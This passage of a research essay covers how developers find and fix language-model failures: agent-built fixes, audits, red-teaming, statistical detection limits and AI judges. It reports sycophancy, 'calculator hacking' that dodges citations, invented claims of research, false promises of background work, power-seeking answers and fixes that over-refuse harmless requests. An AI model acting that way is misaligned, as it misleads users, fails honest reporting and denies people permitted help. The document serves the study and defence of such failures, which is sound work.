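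Wen and colleagues took one of the best methods that agents found in the earlier Anthropic experiment and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect the way they adapted the method was at fault, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

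### Can a fix go too far?

A model can stop flattering people by becoming disagreeable. Even a small side effect like this matters because situations that call for encouragement are often more common than those that call for objection. Suppose 1,000 users ask about a risky plan and 10,000 ask about a sound one. A fix that cuts flattery of risky plans from 20% to 5% spares 150 people, but if it also makes the model discourage an extra 2% of those with sound plans, it harms 200.

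A3's benign conversations test for one kind of needless disagreement, in which the model refuses to accept a mistake that the user has correctly pointed out. The low rate of 1.1% is reassuring, but A3 generated the test itself. Neither project measured whether the repaired models became colder or lectured users who had asked only for practical help.

There is direct evidence of overcorrection on refusals. In the week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method closed far more of the safety gap than the eventual winner, but it failed the researchers' check for refusing too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods rejected in that run, 69 failed this check. The same thing happened with the jailbreak teams that optimized for a single benchmark. On one benchmark, the methods rejected for refusing too much had closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the accepted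 ones. Without a check on harmless requests, the agents would have produced models that scored higher but were much less useful.

Checks of this kind can miss moderate damage. The three general benchmarks in the main study were small, and a method could lose about 11 to 13 points on one of them before the program disqualified it. The winning methods for all ten failures made the models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within its margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten happened by chance. Anthropic's summary is therefore too generous in saying that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". Users might notice a 10-point loss in following instructions sooner than the original failure.

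The agents did learn to guard against some overcorrection. The winning method for deception trained the model on pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything. Atreja and colleagues also found such near-miss examples, which make up 25–35% of the training data in Pioneer Agent, to be essential. On their artificial logs, simpler retraining without these precautions lowered performance by up to 43 points.

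For sycophancy, a developer could add a similar check by giving the old and new models the same conversations about sound plans and asking people which replies they would rather receive. If they chose the old model's, the developer would still have to read the replies to find out whether the new model had lost harmless warmth or only false praise.

### Starting from a new failure

Neither project shows that agents can repair a new production failure for real users. The August study started with public benchmarks that people had already designed. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 model replies to confirm that the labels were right and that the test provoked the intended behaviour. The agents also had a survey of earlier research on each failure, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. A new failure might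 have no benchmark and little earlier research.

Chen and colleagues recognise this limitation and list as future work a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test. A3 already does part of this, but Zhang and colleagues tried it on well-known problems and did not measure how the repaired models performed with real users. Pioneer Agent starts from logged failures, but its developers built even its trial deployments from public benchmarks.

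A developer could combine the two approaches. A3's method would expand a complaint into a set of conversations, people would check the grader and a sample of the conversations, and a team of agents would then search for a fix. The developer would then compare how often the failure occurred in production before and after the fix. None of these studies has made that comparison. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's work on GPT-5, where sycophancy also fell in live use, but people, not agents, designed that training.

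### Which steps are now fast?

Offline work has become much faster at every scale. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that Nubank, a digital bank, ran batches of 100 simulated customer-service conversations in under ten minutes. The simulations revealed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before any customer encountered them. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems. Nubank still based its deployment decisions on live evaluation.

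OpenAI's check of its GPT-5.4 forecasts shows how much longer it takes to learn from users. The GPT-5.4 system card reports that OpenAI piloted the forecasts before release. Williams and colleagues checked them against two weeks of real conversations, starting about a week after release. In those two weeks, a single GPU could have completed more than 600 training runs of 30 minutes each.

| Step | Time | Needs live users? |
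|---|---|---|
| Running 100 simulated conversations at Nubank | under 10 minutes | no |
| Training a small model with one candidate fix | about 30 minutes | no |
| Searching for a fix with five agents | up to 48 hours | no |
| Searching for training data for the early Opus 4.8 | about 60 hours | no |
| Searching for a joint fix for ten failures in a 32- or 72-billion-parameter model | 7 days | no |
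| Running a live A/B test | days or weeks | yes |
| Collecting real GPT-5.4 conversations to check the forecasts | 2 weeks, after a wait of about a week | yes |

The 30 minutes cover only the training. A team of five agents finished about 150 methods in at most 48 hours, or roughly one every 20 minutes, so each agent needed about an hour and a half for a full cycle of reading, writing, training and scoring. The cycle will be longer for some failures. Chen and colleagues expect that harder ones may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and extra computing power cannot shorten a single task of that kind to half an hour.

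The production check is slow for a large company like OpenAI because the company has to wait for typical use. Failure rates vary from week to week, and people need time to discover what a new model can do and to build up long conversations with it. ChatGPT very quickly produces the roughly 118,000 replies needed to detect a halving from 40 failures per 100,000, but a company whose chatbot writes 1,000 replies a day would need about four months to collect them.

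People also still need to decide what the agents should improve. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. For example, a developer might be able to test 150 fixes in two days but need two weeks to write and check a good set of tests.

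## Does the next unanticipated failure stay invisible?

The prompts in a regression set come from known failures, and its graders check only for the behaviours named in their instructions. Suppose a new model tells the candle-shop owner frankly that her plan is risky, but falsely claims to have checked local rents. A sycophancy grader would pass this reply. Adding more flattery prompts wouldn't help, because no grader checks for invented research. If the developer relies only on the regression set, the failure will stay invisible until users run into it.

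Developers have other methods, though, and which of them could work depends on why nobody tested for the failure. Sometimes people foresaw the failure but never wrote a test for it, as with GPT-4o's flattery. Sometimes nobody foresaw it, but the conversations users already have are enough to trigger it, as with calculator hacking. Other failures can happen only after a model gets a new tool or people use it in a new way, so no past conversation contains the situation.

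### Foreseen failures without a test

When a developer has a written rule against a behaviour, someone can find a missing test by going through the rules one at a time. Working out which questions will make the model break a rule is harder. "The assistant should not be sexist" applies to every conversation, but a few hundred prompts written by hand will cover only the situations their writers thought of.

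Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such questions in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave. They search for a category of questions, described in plain language, such as "The query asks about dogs," whereas other automated methods often end up with one strangely worded prompt that no real user would type. If many different questions in a category cause the failure, real users who ask similar ones will probably encounter it too.

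The researchers collected 1.4 million questions from public datasets, including WildChat, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each question's tone, style, content and format. They used the descriptions to train one small model that proposes realistic categories and another that writes realistic questions for a given category. They also trained a scoring model for each of 12 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Each scoring model rates how badly a reply breaks its rule.

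They then searched in two ways. First, they used reinforcement learning to train the category model to propose categories whose questions drew high scores, keeping the question model fixed so that the questions stayed natural. Second, they kept a pool of the five worst question-and-reply pairs found so far. A language model described what the five questions had in common, the question model wrote new questions from parts of that description and from random categories, and the worst results entered the pool. Dropping parts of the description showed which parts mattered.

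Reinforcement learning and the pool both beat random sampling of categories in every comparison, with about 100,000 questions to the target model each time. On the rule against supporting illegal behaviour, for example, the best category found for GPT-4.1 Mini scored −1.63 with random sampling, 2.40 with reinforcement learning and 2.13 with the pool. The scale is arbitrary, so the scores rank the searches but don't measure how often the model breaks the rule.

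When users asked Claude Opus 4.1 for ten brief business ideas in the "grey market" for cars, which is unofficial but legal, it often suggested felonies such as staging insurance claims. Claude Sonnet 4, asked for an essay about the Spring Festival, described memories of a childhood in China. A person writing tests for illegal advice or false claims of human experience would be unlikely to think of either request.

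Some of the findings are debatable. One is that Llama 3.1 8B broke the rule against advocating AI supremacy by listing "AI Domination" in an imagined timeline of future centuries, which is closer to science fiction than to advocacy. A developer would need people to read the results before treating them as faults. A category with a high failure rate may also matter little in practice, because its contribution to the overall failure rate is its share of traffic multiplied by the failure rate within it. If one question in a million belongs to the car category and half the replies to those questions suggest a crime, the category adds only 0.05 failures per 100,000 replies.

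Every search also starts from a rule. Rahn and colleagues can find an unexpected trigger for a failure that someone has already named, which would have been very useful for GPT-4o. But their scoring models would not detect a new kind of failure that breaks none of the 12 rules.

### Would an audit have caught calculator hacking?

Nobody at OpenAI had a rule or a grader for calculator hacking before GPT-5.1. But it is triggered in ordinary situations, because people often ask questions that involve a little arithmetic. Using the new model to replay a random sample of past conversations would therefore produce examples, and someone would only have to notice them.

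Deployment simulation relies on an automated audit to detect unanticipated failures. In the procedure Williams and colleagues registered for GPT-5.4, a separate review then determines whether what the audit found is a new kind of failure.

Williams and colleagues report that this audit, run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have revealed calculator hacking before the model's release. No prompt in the simulation had been chosen to provoke the behaviour, and the audit did not depend on a grader for it, so unanticipated failures need not stay invisible. OpenAI later included a regression test for the behaviour in the GPT-5.4 system card, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

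The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a single case and the researchers already knew about the failure when they ran the audit. Even if they didn't adjust the audit to find it, they knew which findings to take seriously. They describe the behaviour as relatively prevalent and call the result "limited positive evidence" of the audit's sensitivity. They also say that calculator hacking is the only significant new misalignment in ChatGPT they are aware of from these releases. They wouldn't know about a failure that both users and the audit missed, so catching the one known case doesn't mean that the audit finds everything.

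OpenAI could test the audit more strictly by planting invented faults. One team would alter, say, 30 replies out of 700,000 so that the model claims to have consulted a colleague, and another team would run the audit without knowing what to look for. Repeating this with different faults and different numbers of altered replies would show how rare a failure can be before the audit misses it.

The audit also depends on how well the simulation copies the product, because a poor copy of a tool can hide a new failure as well as distort the forecast for an old one. The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was so low that 200,000 simulated replies would contain only three or four examples, compared with about 70 at the real rate. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the audit might well have missed it.

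### How rare a failure can an audit detect?

Williams and colleagues also calculated what a clean audit would prove. They registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur above a certain rate in GPT-5.4's real ChatGPT traffic. Their calculation is for conversations sampled after release, but the same reasoning applies to a simulation.

They assumed that the audit finds any new type of failure that appears at least 10 times in the sample, and that there are at most 10 new types. They wanted the chance of missing any type above the limit to be no more than 5%. Sharing that 5% equally among 10 types allows 0.5% for each. The detection limit θ is then the rate at which a type would appear fewer than 10 times with a probability of 0.5%:

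P(Binomial(N, θ) < 10) = 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

For rare events in a large sample, the count approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean Nθ. A Poisson count falls below 10 with a probability of 0.5% when its mean is about 20. The sample held about 700,000 conversations, so

θ ≈ 20 / 700,000 ≈ 2.9 per 100,000

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new type of failure. If the assumptions hold, OpenAI can be 95% confident that no new type occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies.

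Raising the maximum number of types from 10 to 100 increases the required mean only from 20 to about 24, and the detection limit to 3.4 per 100,000. The assumption that the audit never misses a type with 10 examples matters much more. If the audit recognises only half of the examples and still needs to recognise 10, the detection limit with 10 types doubles to 5.7 per 100,000. If it doesn't count the behaviour as a fault, no sample is large enough to reveal it. For instance, an auditor that rates warmth highly might read thousands of flattering replies without flagging any.

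A large product can produce many failures even if its failure rate is below the limit. People query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). The table applies the same calculation to samples of different sizes and shows how many failures a rate exactly at the limit would produce in a billion replies.

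| Replies audited | Detection limit, per 100,000 | Failures in a billion replies at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 700,000 | 2.9 | about 29,000 |
| 10 million | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 200 million | 0.01 | 100 |

The last row corresponds to one failure in ten million replies. Williams and colleagues use a catastrophic failure of that rarity to illustrate what their method would probably miss. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing even one example (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000). A mild fault this rare hardly matters, but detailed help with a weapon might do serious harm the first time it happened. A clean audit of a random sample provides almost no reassurance about failures like that.

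### Estimating the share of failures still unseen

A developer can also ask how likely it is that the next failure in the log will be of a type the log doesn't yet contain. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a simple answer:

chance that the next failure is of an unseen type ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of failures logged and n₁ is the number of failure types that appear exactly once. Suppose a log contains 200 failures: 120 cases of flattery, 50 invented tool results, 22 false promises of background work and 8 failures that are each the only one of their type. The estimate, n₁/N, is 8/200, or 4%.

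To see why this works, you can remove one failure at random from the log. The other 199 will include its type unless it was one of the eight whose type occurred only once, so it will look new 4% of the time. If the next failure resembles a random one from the log, it should look new about as often. If 1% of all replies fail in some way, failures of unseen types make up about 40 of every 100,000 replies. You can't tell from the estimate whether these belong to one fairly common type or a thousand rare ones, or whether any of the types is dangerous.

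The developer has to calculate this estimate from the raw log, because a regression set with one example of each type of failure would have n₁ equal to N and give an estimate of 100%. The result also depends on how finely people divide the types. If they count flattery about business, poetry and medication separately, more types will appear only once, which raises the estimate. Two hundred similar replies to a single user can lower it by adding many failures of one type that are not independent of one another.

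The estimate's central assumption is that the next failure comes from the same distribution as the logged ones, and a new model breaks it. Suppose every type of failure in GPT-5's log had appeared many times. The estimate would be close to zero, which would be a reasonable forecast for GPT-5's next failure but useless for GPT-5.1, whose training created a new type of failure, calculator hacking. New users and new tools also change the distribution. The developer can partly avoid the problem by replaying past conversations with the new model, auditing the replies and applying the formula to the failures found there. The estimate then applies to the new model, but only on the old conversations and only for failures the audit can recognise.

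### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Once researchers have identified a failure and have a reliable grader for it, they can estimate its rate even when it is far too rare for ordinary sampling to detect. They do this by examining how close the model comes to failing.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour. Two prompts may both get clean replies in a small test, even if one has a 1% chance of a bad reply and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance. Most of the risk usually comes from a few prompts with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include prompts with even higher ones.

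The researchers found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. They transform each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores in the test and the logarithm of how rare each score is. Extending the line predicts the worst prompt in a much larger set. In terms of probabilities, this means that the exponent shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴·⁵. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If the pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400, and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻²·⁵, or 1 in 340. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts would have had good reason to worry without having seen a single failure.

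Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The probabilities involved were very small, and the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time. Even so, developers should treat any single forecast as a rough warning.

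The method also worked without hostile users. The researchers had Claude write 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and personalities, then measured how likely each was to make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The predicted maximum probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do in real work.

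The small and large sets came from the same source, so the experiments didn't test what happens when users change. The largest deployments were also at most a thousand times the size of the test. Predicting failures across billions of prompts would require extrapolating much further, and nobody could check the result before release.

#### Borrowing a less safe model

Angell and colleagues instead study how often a model misbehaves on one particular prompt. They gave five small open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely reply, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it produced at least one harmful reply for 74.0% of the requests.

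Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's activations to make an unsafe version that produces harmful replies often, sampled from that version and then corrected for the difference:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here k is the number of sampled replies, h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of writing x, and q(x) is the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version writes a certain harmful reply 20% of the time and the original writes it once in 10,000 replies, each occurrence counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. On average, the corrected estimate equals the original model's true rate.

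This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy, and it worked for sycophancy and hallucination as well as harmful requests. In the candle shop example, a developer could build an overly flattering version of the model and use it to estimate how often the real one would flatter her. But Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change a prompt's failure rate by several powers of ten. An accurate rate for her exact message would be a poor guide to the rate for a neighbour who asked the same thing differently, so the developer would have to estimate the rate for many wordings.

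Pernice and Aranguri report a further reduction in rollouts in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They mixed the word-by-word predictions of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that researchers had altered to stop it refusing. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share of the mixture increased. If a mixture with 70% of the original complies 1% of the time and one with 80% complies 0.1% of the time, extending the line gives a predicted rate of 0.001% for the original.

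Their claim of "30× fewer" samples applies only to separating prompts that produced at least one harmful reply in 100,000 attempts from prompts that produced none. A method can rank prompts correctly and still give the wrong rate for each. The result also comes from one small model, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line may not hold elsewhere.

All these estimates require someone to name the behaviour and supply a way to recognise it, so they would not have revealed calculator hacking. Logit diff amplification, a related technique that Pernice and Aranguri cite, may be better suited to discovery. It exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model so that rare, unwanted behaviour becomes common enough to see. A developer could exaggerate what an update had changed and read the replies without deciding beforehand what to look for. The exaggeration itself might cause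 some of the faults, so the developer would still have to check whether the updated model ever showed them without it.

### New tools and new uses

Developers can use old conversations to find failures that involve new tools, as long as they give the new model those tools. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, for example, occurred on WildChat prompts from users who never had the tool involved.

Suppose OpenAI lets ChatGPT send email. In an old conversation, the candle-shop owner asked it to draft a letter to her landlord. A developer could replay that request with a simulated email tool and find that the new model sends the letter without asking her. But she would never have asked the old chatbot to spend a month negotiating her lease, because it couldn't. Replaying old requests therefore won't show whether the new model would start making promises to the landlord in the third week of a negotiation.

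Williams and colleagues accept this limit. They say that even sampling risky conversations more heavily would not be enough if a new ability creates risks that old prefixes don't bring out. Groups of agents that exchange messages are an example, because people had little reason to record such conversations before the agents existed.

Tests built from past traffic therefore largely fail to reveal unanticipated failures in new uses. The developer can still have people imagine how the tool might go wrong and write scenarios by hand, but these only cover failures they foresee. A small trial with real users can reveal failures they did not foresee. If 1,000 people each received 20 replies a day for two weeks, the developer would have 280,000 replies to audit. By the earlier calculation, the detection limit would be about 7 per 100,000. In practice it would be higher, because replies to the same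 person are not independent, and people who volunteer for a trial may use the tool differently from later users.

### AI judges of live conversations

After release, the developer can see how users react to the new model's replies, which a replay cannot show. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these reactions to search for failures. Reasoning models acting as judges read past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data. Without a list of failures to look for, they search for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then consider whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused it. They quote their evidence, and a further step groups similar problems.

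In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and the macro deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so a grader who read only the reply might have passed it. The mistake became clear when the user was dismayed to lose the data. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive messages by offering to do the next step instead of doing it. Each offer was harmless on its own, and the fault became clear only when the user told it to stop.

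OpenAI tested the judges on a set of conversations that human experts had labelled, with problems deliberately over-represented. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than the still older o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at rating their severity. Sheahan expects detection to keep improving as models do. That seems likely for the failures in this test. But the replies being judged came from GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the test doesn't show whether a judge could catch subtler faults in a model more capable than itself.

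As another check, OpenAI had the judges compare three models from their conversations alone. The judges rated GPT-5 as less warm than GPT-4o but with fewer untrue statements, and GPT-5.1 as better than GPT-5 at following instructions. Users and OpenAI had already noticed these differences, so the result shows that the judges respond to real differences, but finding an unknown failure is harder. Some of the published examples were also familiar types. For instance, false promises of background work are among the 20 categories in OpenAI's forecasting study.

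A worsening mood is a fairly weak signal. Sheahan reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and violations occur in 4% of those and 2% of the rest. The judges would then search a group containing only about a tenth of all violations. Sheahan calls one discovery "a fortunate catch". The judges examined that conversation because the user seemed distressed, but the distress was in messages asking someone else for money, which the user wanted ChatGPT to rewrite. ChatGPT had helped with what may have been a scam.

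The signal is weakest for failures that users enjoy or can't detect. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o did well in its A/B test because people liked it, and someone who is told that her business plan is brilliant will probably leave in a better mood. A person who believes that ChatGPT looked up a figure has no reason to be annoyed that it only did a calculation. The judges can notice problems that the user missed, but only in conversations where something else had already upset the user. To catch flattery or calculator hacking, they would also have to read a random sample of conversations in which the user seemed happy.
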